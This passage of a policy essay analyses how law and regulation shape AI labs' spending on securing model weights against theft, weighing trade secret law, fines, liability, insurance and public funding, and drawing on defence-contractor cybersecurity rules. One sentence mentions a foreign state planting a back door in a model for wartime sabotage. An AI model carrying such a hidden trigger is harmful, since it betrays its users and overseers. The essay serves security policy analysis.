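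Without such a law, Friedman and colleagues expected firms to protect themselves in wasteful ways. An employer might divide a job among more people so that each knew less, or hire relatives for their loyalty even if they were worse at the work. The photographers in *du Pont* spent money on a plane and a pilot only to take something from its owner, and DuPont would have spent more on a roof to stop them. A law that makes these expenses pointless saves the money. Lemley (2008), in *Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, gives the historical example of medieval guilds, which had no legal means of protecting their technical knowledge and went to great lengths to keep it from outsiders. Chiang, in *The Economic Structure of Trade Secret Law*, argues that the law's main purpose is to dissuade owners from inefficient self-protection rather than to encourage invention.

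Limited evidence suggests that companies spend less on security where they can rely on courts to enforce trade secret rights. Written Description's *The Trade Secret-Contract Interface* (2018) retells a story from the law professor Michael Risch, whose client had opened a development centre in China. The centre had fingerprint scanners, special locks on the computers, almost no internet access and expensive equipment to scan outgoing email. The company used none of these measures in the United States, and Risch attributed the difference to its belief that it could not enforce trade secret rights in China. This is only one client's story, but several of the measures resemble what RAND recommends for labs that want to stop insiders.

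Whether lower spending makes the weights less secure depends on how the law reduces it. Suppose the threat of prison deters half of potential thieves, so the chance of theft with no security falls from 20 percent to 10. The lab in the example cuts its spending to $124 million, but the risk still falls from 6.3 to 4.5 percent. If courts instead restore 36 percent of the loss, the lab also spends less, but the risk rises from 6.3 to 7.9 percent because nobody has been deterred.

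Both effects are strongest for thieves whom a court can reach. The law may deter an engineer with a career and a house to lose, but it probably won't deter a foreign intelligence officer. Alarms and access lists help against both, so a lab that relaxes its controls because its engineers fear the law also makes theft easier for the intelligence officer.

Trade secret law may also change how rivals copy a model. Friedman and colleagues treat theft and reverse engineering as substitutes, so punishing only theft pushes competitors towards reverse engineering. They welcomed this because a competitor who takes a product apart often learns how to improve it. Punishing theft also gives the owner more reason to spend on blocking lawful copying, because that spending achieves less if the secret is likely to be stolen anyway. For an AI lab, that could mean spending more on detecting distillation and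 less on guarding the weights.

By their analysis, a lab can also spend too much on security. Part of an owner's loss is a gain to someone else, because competition from the copy lowers prices. If an American rival stole the weights, used them only to sell a cheaper chatbot and did no external harm, half of the lab's $5 billion loss might pass to the rival and its customers. Society's loss would then be $2.5 billion and the right spending $124 million, so the lab would be spending too much. (A fuller account would include the weaker incentive to train the next model.) With $45 billion of external harm, the same correction lowers the right figure only from $900 million to about $875 million.

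### Does requiring precautions help?

The law professor Robert Bone has argued since 1998 that trade secret law has no convincing justification of its own. He replied to his critics in *The (Still) Shaky Foundations of Trade Secret Law* (2014) and remained sceptical. He would limit protection mostly to contract, so an owner could sue an employee who broke a promise but would have a weaker claim against a stranger. Defenders of trade secret law argue that it lets owners spend less on precautions. According to the blog Written Description, Bone thinks this argument neglects the difficulty of detecting theft and the cost of going to court.

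Both points apply strongly to weights. A lab cannot recover anything for a theft it never notices, and the legal fees from a long case against a foreign company could use up much of what it wins. If these problems cut the average recovery from 36 to 10 percent of the loss, the lab in the example would spend $200 million on security. The law would then do little to reduce the lab's security spending or weaken its security.

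The requirement to take reasonable measures gives owners a reason to keep spending on security, because an owner that relaxes too much loses its claim. The law professor Deepa Varadarajan found that scholars had struggled to explain this requirement. A landowner does not have to fence a field to own it, and making trade secret owners pay for secrecy seems to undo the savings that the law is supposed to bring. She suggests comparing the requirement to possession in property law, where people acquire some things by openly taking control of them.

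Judge Posner gave a more practical explanation in *Rockwell Graphic Systems, Inc. v. DEV Industries, Inc.* (1991). Rockwell made printing presses and kept its drawings of replacement parts in a vault, but it let 200 engineers and many outside machine shops make copies, and tens of thousands were in circulation. A competitor run by a former employee had 100 of the drawings. Rockwell's precautions mattered partly as evidence. If it had guarded the drawings well, the competitor was less likely to have obtained them honestly, and Rockwell's spending on protection also suggested that the drawings were valuable.

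Posner judged whether security precautions were reasonable by weighing their costs against their benefits. Rockwell could have banned copying of its drawings, but its engineers would then have had to share a single drawing. He concluded that "perfect security is not optimum security" and thought a jury could find that the company had done enough.

The example shows what difference such a requirement could make. Suppose courts restore 36 percent of the loss, but only to a lab that has spent a minimum amount on precautions:

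- If the minimum is below $153 million, it changes nothing. The lab spends $153 million, as it would if courts required no precautions at all.
- If a court balances the owner's own costs and losses perfectly, it sets the minimum at $216 million. The lab spends that, which is the same as it would spend with no trade secret law.
- A stricter court could push the lab up to about $406 million. Above that, the claim is not worth the expense, and the lab gives it up and goes back to spending $216 million.

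Trade secret law could therefore raise security, but only if courts required more than the owner would choose to buy for itself. Current law seems to add little, because a frontier lab would probably buy the basic access controls that courts expect even if the law didn't require them. Even the strictest minimum that the lab would accept is less than half of the $900 million that society would want it to spend.

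### When an export penalty reaches the victim

Export penalties add to a lab's losses from a theft only if the lab has to pay them. A lab robbed by a foreign hacker usually owes nothing unless it knowingly let the theft continue, so in the ordinary case the expected penalty is zero and the lab in the example still spends $216 million on security.

Changing the law to fine labs whose weights are stolen would not help much if the fine were small. If BIS charged each lab a fixed penalty of about $374,000, the lab in the example would increase its security spending by about $12,000. If BIS valued the weights at a training cost of $1 billion and charged twice that, the lab's spending would rise to $274 million. Such a rule would also punish labs that were robbed despite excellent security.

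A condition on the lab's own transfers is more promising, because it applies whether or not anyone steals anything. The storage requirement for foreign data centres in the 2025 licence exception was one such condition. Suppose meeting such a condition required $900 million of security spending, at a net cost to the lab of $468 million. The lab would comply if using the foreign sites was worth more to it than that net cost. BIS would not need to guess the chance of theft or the size of the harm, although it would have to check the data centres. But the condition would not affect a lab that kept all its weights in the United States.

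### A required level, with and without inspectors

A law requiring the $900 million level would only need to make ignoring it more expensive than obeying it, even if the lab didn't care about other people's losses. In the example, ignoring the law saves the lab $468 million.

If an inspector were certain to find the shortfall, any fine above $468 million would be enough. If the inspector found it half the time, the fine would have to be about $935 million. The EU's maximum fine, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, would exceed $468 million for a lab with turnover above about $15.6 billion, but the EU has no defined security level for inspectors to check. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too low to enforce such a level unless a court counted hundreds of violations.

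Now suppose that nobody inspects, and the regulator learns of the shortfall only when it hears of a theft, which again happens after one theft in ten. The lab could respond to the threat of a fine by spending $450 million to comply partially. To make full compliance cheaper, the fine would have to be about $101 billion, which no regulator could realistically collect.

Some requirements can work without regular inspection. Once a lab has installed slow cables or put up a shielded building, ignoring the rule saves it little, because it has already spent most of the money. A rule can also have some effect if employees can see the lab breaking it and the law protects those who report it. Inspectors should concentrate on measures like approval steps, because these take up researchers' time every day and a manager can turn them off in a minute.

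A legal requirement also has to specify measures or results, since a lab could spend $900 million badly.

### Do labs have enough at stake already?

One objection is that frontier labs would protect their most valuable asset without a legal requirement. If a theft would cost the lab $50 billion instead of $5 billion, it would spend $900 million on security without any legal rule. If the theft would also cause $45 billion of harm to others, the lab should spend about $1.3 billion. It would still spend too little, but the risk of theft would be only slightly higher, at 2 percent instead of about 1.5 percent.

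The objection is persuasive for theft by a competitor. It is much weaker for theft by an intelligence service, because a service that uses the model in secret takes no customers and the lab keeps its own copy. If espionage were the only threat and would cost the lab $1 billion, the lab would spend only $41 million and accept a 14 percent chance of theft, though the harm to others might be as large as before. Nevo gives a similar example of sabotage. If a foreign state hides a back door in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits do not suffer during peacetime.

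Competition can make the lab count even less of the loss from a theft. A lab that expects a better model to replace this one within months may ignore losses after that point. If it counts half of the $5 billion loss, it spends $124 million on security. It spends the same amount if it counts the full loss but each dollar of security also costs it another dollar in delayed research. With both effects, it spends $58 million, and the chance of theft is almost 13 percent.

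Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in security on its own puts itself at a disadvantage, and Anthropic gives a similar reason for not committing to SL4 alone. A requirement that applied to every lab would remove much of this disadvantage, though not against foreign labs it didn't cover. Competition could also lead a lab to spend more on security. If the lab's whole value lies in being a few months ahead, a theft that gives its closest competitor the same model would erase that lead. It would then have a reason to guard against competitors, but less reason to guard against criminals who want the model for something else.

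### Thefts that nobody discovers or reports

If regulators hear about one theft in ten, a fine has to be ten times the external harm, or $450 billion in the example, to have its full effect. A fine equal to the harm, $45 billion, would make the lab treat each theft as costing it only $9.5 billion and spend about $336 million on security.

Fining a lab only when a theft is discovered also gives it a reason not to look for thefts. Suppose a new monitoring system would raise the chance of discovering a theft from one in ten to one in two, without making theft less likely. With a $5 billion fine and a 6.3 percent chance of theft, the system would increase the lab's expected fines by about $126 million. The lab might refuse the system even if it were free, although earlier discovery could help hospitals and governments prepare for an attack. A lab that has already found signs of a theft has a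 similar reason to stop investigating before it is sure.

This is a good argument for fining poor security instead of fining theft. If the penalty depends on what inspectors find in routine checks, discovering a theft doesn't increase it. A regulator could also reduce penalties for labs that report promptly and impose much higher ones for concealment. Neither change would remove the commercial reasons for silence, such as frightened customers and a falling share price. A duty to report therefore needs an independent check, such as a right for inspectors to read the access logs.

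### Liability, insurance and public money

**Strict liability** would make the lab pay for harm done with its stolen weights, even if it had been careful. In principle this is the neatest solution, because the lab would count the full $50 billion of harm and spend $900 million on security, and no official would have to decide which measures it needed.

Liability would work less well in practice. Victims would have to show that the attacker used that particular model, which a thief would have good reason to hide. If they could show this after only one theft in ten, the lab would spend $336 million on security, the same as with the fine. The lab also can't pay more than it has. If every victim could prove a claim but the lab could pay out only $10 billion, it would spend $448 million on security. American courts are often reluctant to make one party pay for another's deliberate crime, so a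 legislature would probably have to create this liability.

Negligence, which makes the lab pay only if it was careless, works better than strict liability when victims often can't prove their claims. Suppose a court knew that the right level of security spending was $900 million and excused any lab that spent that much. Reaching that level would remove the lab's entire liability, which is a stronger incentive than a small reduction in risk. In the example, the lab would spend the full $900 million as long as victims could prove their claims after at least about 23 percent of thefts. Under strict liability, with claims provable after 23 percent of thefts, it would spend only about $450 million. But this assumes that the court can identify the right level, and experts disagree about which measures would stop a state from stealing the weights. If the court set the level too low, labs would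 have no reason to exceed it.

**Insurance** could make liability an incentive to spend on security even when the harm would exceed the lab's assets, provided the law made labs buy enough cover. If the insurer set the premium at its own expected cost, cover for the $45 billion would cost about $2.8 billion if the lab spent $216 million on security, and $900 million if it spent $900 million. The lab would choose the higher security spending, and the insurer would have its own reason to send inspectors.

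That depends on the insurer being able to tell good security from bad. If it charged every lab the same premium, the lab would go back to spending $216 million. If it also covered the lab's own loss at a flat rate, the lab would have no financial reason to spend anything. Very few thefts of frontier weights are known, so insurers have little data for setting premiums, and a single flaw in widely used software could expose several labs at once. Cyber policies also commonly exclude some attacks by states, the attacks labs find hardest to stop. A lab also has no reason to buy cover for harm to others until the law makes it liable for that harm.

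**Public funding** avoids the problems of proof and bankruptcy because the money is paid before any theft. If security mostly benefits other people, there is a case for making them pay for it. In the example, 90 percent of the harm falls on outsiders, and the government would have to pay 90 cents of every security dollar, or $810 million, to persuade one lab to spend $900 million. A contract that paid the lab $468 million to reach the higher level would be cheaper, but the government would have to check that the lab did what it promised.

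A simple grant might not improve security. If the government gave the lab $100 million of security equipment, the lab would cut its own spending from $216 million to $116 million, and the chance of theft would stay the same. Public money does more when it pays for security measures that labs would not buy themselves.

Nevo's proposal largely fits that description. He wants the US government to fund research into chips that resist physical tampering, and to share anti-tamper technology it has so far withheld. The Defense or Energy Department would first build small pilot facilities that could run models but not train them. In an emergency, these could also secure a model that was found to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale SL5 data centres would follow, which the government would own and run in partnership with companies, much as it does the national laboratories. He estimates the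 cost at tens of billions of dollars.

Labs would probably not pay for such a facility on their own, for the same reason that the lab in the example refuses the $1 billion building. Even if someone else paid for it, work there would still be slower, so the government would have to require labs to move their most dangerous models in, or offer them something they wanted in return, such as scarce computing power.

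## What similar duties did in other industries

No frontier lab has yet worked under a detailed legal standard for guarding its weights, so evidence on whether such duties work has to come from other organisations that hold sensitive information. American defence contractors are the closest match, because foreign states also try to steal from them.

### A test that contractors marked themselves

The US Department of Defense buys from about 200,000 companies, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Many of them hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but unclassified government material. Since 2017 those companies have had to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements. Most are ordinary precautions, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, limiting access by job, and reviewing activity logs.

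Each contractor scores itself and enters the result in a government database. A company that meets every requirement scores 110, and one that misses enough of them can score below zero. A low score did not disqualify a company that had a written plan to fix the gaps, and the NIST standard set no deadline for fixing them.

For years the Department of Defense mostly accepted contractors' statements about their cybersecurity. Its own assessors had checked 357 companies by October 2024, according to the department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024).

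Audits suggest that this trust was misplaced. For the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Only nine held controlled unclassified information on their own networks under a current contract, and all nine had deficiencies, including weak passwords, missing multi-factor authentication, known flaws left unfixed and staff with more access than their duties required. The department's contracting offices did not always know which companies held the information. According to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation.

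The 2019 sample was not random, so it cannot give a failure rate for the industry, and a company can violate the standard by missing one of its 110 requirements. There is no measurement from before the duty began, so contractors may have improved and still fallen short. Even so, nineteen failures out of nineteen suggest that a written duty is not enough. California's SB 53 similarly relies on self-reporting, but it gives labs more freedom than contractors, who must at least assess themselves against a list written by someone else.

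### Outside certification, suspended before it started

The department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to replace trust with checks. It revised the programme heavily before making it final in 2024. The programme has three levels:

| Level | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic ones | The company, every year |
| 2 | All 110 in NIST SP 800-171 | The company or, for defence-related information, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
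| 3 | The same 110, plus 24 aimed at sophisticated state attackers | Government assessors, every three years |

A company without the required level could not win the contract. But if it met at least 80 percent of the Level 2 requirements, and the gaps were of a permitted kind, it could get a conditional pass and 180 days to fix the rest. Losing a contract is a useful penalty because it can apply before anyone discovers a theft.

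The first phase, which relies on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. The second phase would have made outside certification common a year later, but the department suspended it on 13 July 2026. Contracting officers had to remove requirements for outside and government certification from current solicitations and existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II*.

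Officials blamed the cost to small businesses and a shortage of assessors (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). At the end of 2025, the 92 approved assessment firms had only 633 certified assessors between them, while the department expected 8,350 medium and large companies to need certificates. GAO had warned in March that the department had no plan for such a shortage, and that waiving the requirement too often could undermine the programme.

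The cost argument is weaker. The Pentagon estimated that a first outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, of which roughly $31,000 would go to the assessor. The Small Business Administration put the total at up to $594,000, but CSIS points out that critics often confuse the price of the assessment with the larger price of meeting the standard. Contractors had been required to meet the standard since 2017. If certification would make many of them pay to meet it for the first time, that is further evidence that they had been getting contracts without complying.

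The department's chief information officer said in September that more than half of over 1,100 responses to a consultation supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many respondents would have had to pay to comply. In October a task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). *CMMC Pause*, by the security company Hive Systems, lists clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks and possibly a narrower restart of the second phase. These were still only options at the end of October. Self-assessment and occasional government checks continue in the meantime.

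So it is too early to tell from CMMC whether certification keeps thieves out. In an industry study that MeriTalk covered in August 2026, only 63 percent of contractors who were assessed early said they had passed the first time, although 97 percent had used an outside firm to prepare. These early volunteers were probably better prepared than most, so outside assessors do seem to find problems that companies overlook in themselves.

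Surveys of self-assessment suggest the same, though most come from vendors. Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps* found that 96 percent of contractors were confident their score would survive scrutiny, while only 29 percent had both a current submission and a government-authorised platform to support it. Kiteworks sells a platform for handling such data, which may explain why it chose that test. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reported in August that contractors had doubts about their own rising scores.

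The pause does not seem to have made companies give up on certification. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey by Redspin in which most respondents had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards one, and security spending had largely stayed the same. This is almost the only spending figure in the CMMC record, and Redspin is in the certification business. One explanation is that large contractors demand certificates from their suppliers to reduce their own risk. Banks and government departments could make similar demands of an AI lab, whatever Congress did.

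Certification also depends on the competence of the certifiers. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that the department had no process for verifying that the CMMC accreditation body authorised only qualified assessment firms. Assessors certifying that AI labs can withstand state hackers would need much rarer skills than CMMC assessors, and their qualifications would be harder to check.

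### Settlements over untrue scores

The False Claims Act makes a company that knowingly lies to get federal money liable for up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A private person who knows about the lie can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. A security engineer whose employer has reported a false score therefore has a financial reason to come forward, which California's whistleblower protection does not provide.

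The defence company MORSE Corp paid $4.6 million in 2025 over an inflated security score. It had given itself 104 out of 110, but an outside consultant told it in July 2022 that the true score was minus 142. It did not correct the database until June 2023, three months after receiving a federal subpoena. Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 over a laboratory that did cyber-defence work for the military and allegedly ran without antivirus software. According to Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*, both cases were about false certification, regardless of whether anyone had broken in.

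ComplexDiscovery's *The DOJ's Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples* counts nine cybersecurity settlements in the 2025 fiscal year, worth more than $52 million. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, counts seven for 2025 and adds that private suits remain the main basis for settlements. The cybersecurity settlements made up less than 1 percent of the total value for all kinds of fraud reported in the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Not all nine cases involved defence contractors, but even if they had, there would have been only about one case for every 930 medium and large companies due for certification.

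Settlements show that the government is enforcing the law, but they don't show that other contractors have improved their security. Still, as with losing a contract, the penalty does not depend on anyone noticing a theft. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* argues that the suspension may even increase the legal risk, because for now the government relies on the scores companies give themselves. The Act's weakness is that it punishes only dishonesty, so a company that truthfully reports a terrible score has made no false claim.

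A lab's commercial weights mostly fall outside these rules. Controlled unclassified information is information that a company holds or creates for the government, so a model that a lab built for its own business does not qualify just because the Pentagon buys access to it. The government would have to require the lab to secure the weights as a term of the contract. If it did, a lab that falsely certified that it met the requirement could face the same kind of suit as MORSE.

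### Laws that make companies admit a breach

In 2003, California began requiring companies to tell people when hackers had taken their personal data. Other states followed at different times, so economists can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used consumers' reports of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1 percent. The result is somewhat fragile, since an earlier version with fewer years of data found no statistically significant effect. It also does not show how much of the reduction came from better security, because a person who gets a warning letter can cancel a credit card, which prevents fraud even if the company that lost the data changes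 nothing.

Murciano-Goroff came closer to measuring precautions in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (2019). He examined the age of companies' web server software, since old versions tend to have known flaws, and found that California's breach disclosure law had led companies to run slightly newer software. Software age measures only one kind of upkeep, not a security budget, but the finding suggests that having to disclose a breach makes companies a little more careful.

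Companies may also respond to the wording of a law more than to its purpose. Many notification laws exempt encrypted data. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011), Miller and Tucker studied American hospitals and found that those with encryption software had no fewer publicised data losses overall and had more losses from insider fraud and missing equipment, perhaps because relying on encryption made them careless about who had access. A regulator that excused labs from reporting the theft of encrypted weights could get a similar result.

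AI labs have no real equivalent to the letter that warns customers of a data breach, because a hospital that learns a model was stolen cannot cancel it the way a customer cancels a card. Breach notification laws also work partly because stolen personal data tends to come to light through fraud, while a stolen model may never be discovered.

### What stronger trade secret laws changed

American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act at different times, and some already had much stronger protection than others. The economist Ivan Png used those differences in *Law and Innovation* (2017) to study company spending on research and development. Where the act strengthened protection more, spending rose among larger companies and in high-technology industries. In a companion paper, *Secrecy and Patents* (2017), he found that companies also patented less, as one would expect if secrecy had become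 a better substitute for patents.

Neither paper measured what companies spent on guarding their secrets. Friedman, Landes and Posner's theory predicts that owners with a stronger legal claim will spend less on security. Png's results are compatible with that, but they are equally compatible with owners spending more because they had more research to protect. Michael Risch's story about his client's fingerprint scanners in China is more relevant to this question than Png's statistics. Research spending would also be a poor proxy for security at an AI lab, because a lab with a bigger research budget can produce more valuable weights without improving its defences.

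### Export penalties for exposed data

The best-known export penalties for exposed data were for access that companies gave their own staff. In 2014 Intevac, a Californian equipment maker, agreed to pay BIS $115,000. It had realised that a Russian engineer in its office needed a licence to see certain controlled technology and had applied for one, but let him keep using the files on its server while it waited.

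In a much larger case, Boeing agreed in February 2024 to pay $51 million to settle 199 alleged violations of the State Department's rules on military technology. Some involved three employees in China who downloaded controlled technical data from a company library between 2013 and 2017. The State Department suspended $24 million of the penalty on condition that Boeing spend it on improving compliance.

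Both companies were penalised for unauthorised access within their own systems, and Intevac also for failing to close that access after it knew of the problem. The penalties did not require proof that the information reached a foreign government. Neither company was hacked, so the cases give a lab a reason to check which employees can open a controlled file but little extra reason to keep outsiders out.

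### A few labs, each with one very valuable file

Frontier labs are easier to regulate than defence contractors because there are so few of them, but this also makes it harder to measure whether a rule works. A government could inspect every lab each year, which was never possible with thousands of defence suppliers. A lab could also easily afford a bill of $594,000, which might drive a small machine shop out of defence work. But economists could not repeat the breach-law studies on labs, because so few thefts are known that a year without one would be almost no evidence that a new rule had worked.

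A contractor that loses some drawings, or a shop that loses some customer records, may also have limited the damage by protecting the rest, whereas a thief who makes one complete copy of a lab's weights has the whole model. A 6 percent improvement is worth having across thousands of identity thefts, but a lab trying to prevent one particular theft would want far more.

The defence record offers the least evidence about state attackers, where it ought to be most useful. The 110 requirements are mostly precautions of the kind RAND places in its first two levels. The 24 extra requirements against advanced attackers were not due to enter contracts with government certification until November 2027, and that schedule is now suspended. The audits show that many companies neglected basic precautions when nobody checked, which is a reason to inspect labs, but they cannot show that a lab that passed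 every inspection would withstand an intelligence service.

Labs also change their systems much faster than the rules for contractors have changed. NIST published a new version of its standard in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the 2020 version. A Level 2 certificate normally lasts three years, and in that time a lab may replace its flagship model several times, move it to new data centres and give AI agents access that no employee had when the assessor visited.
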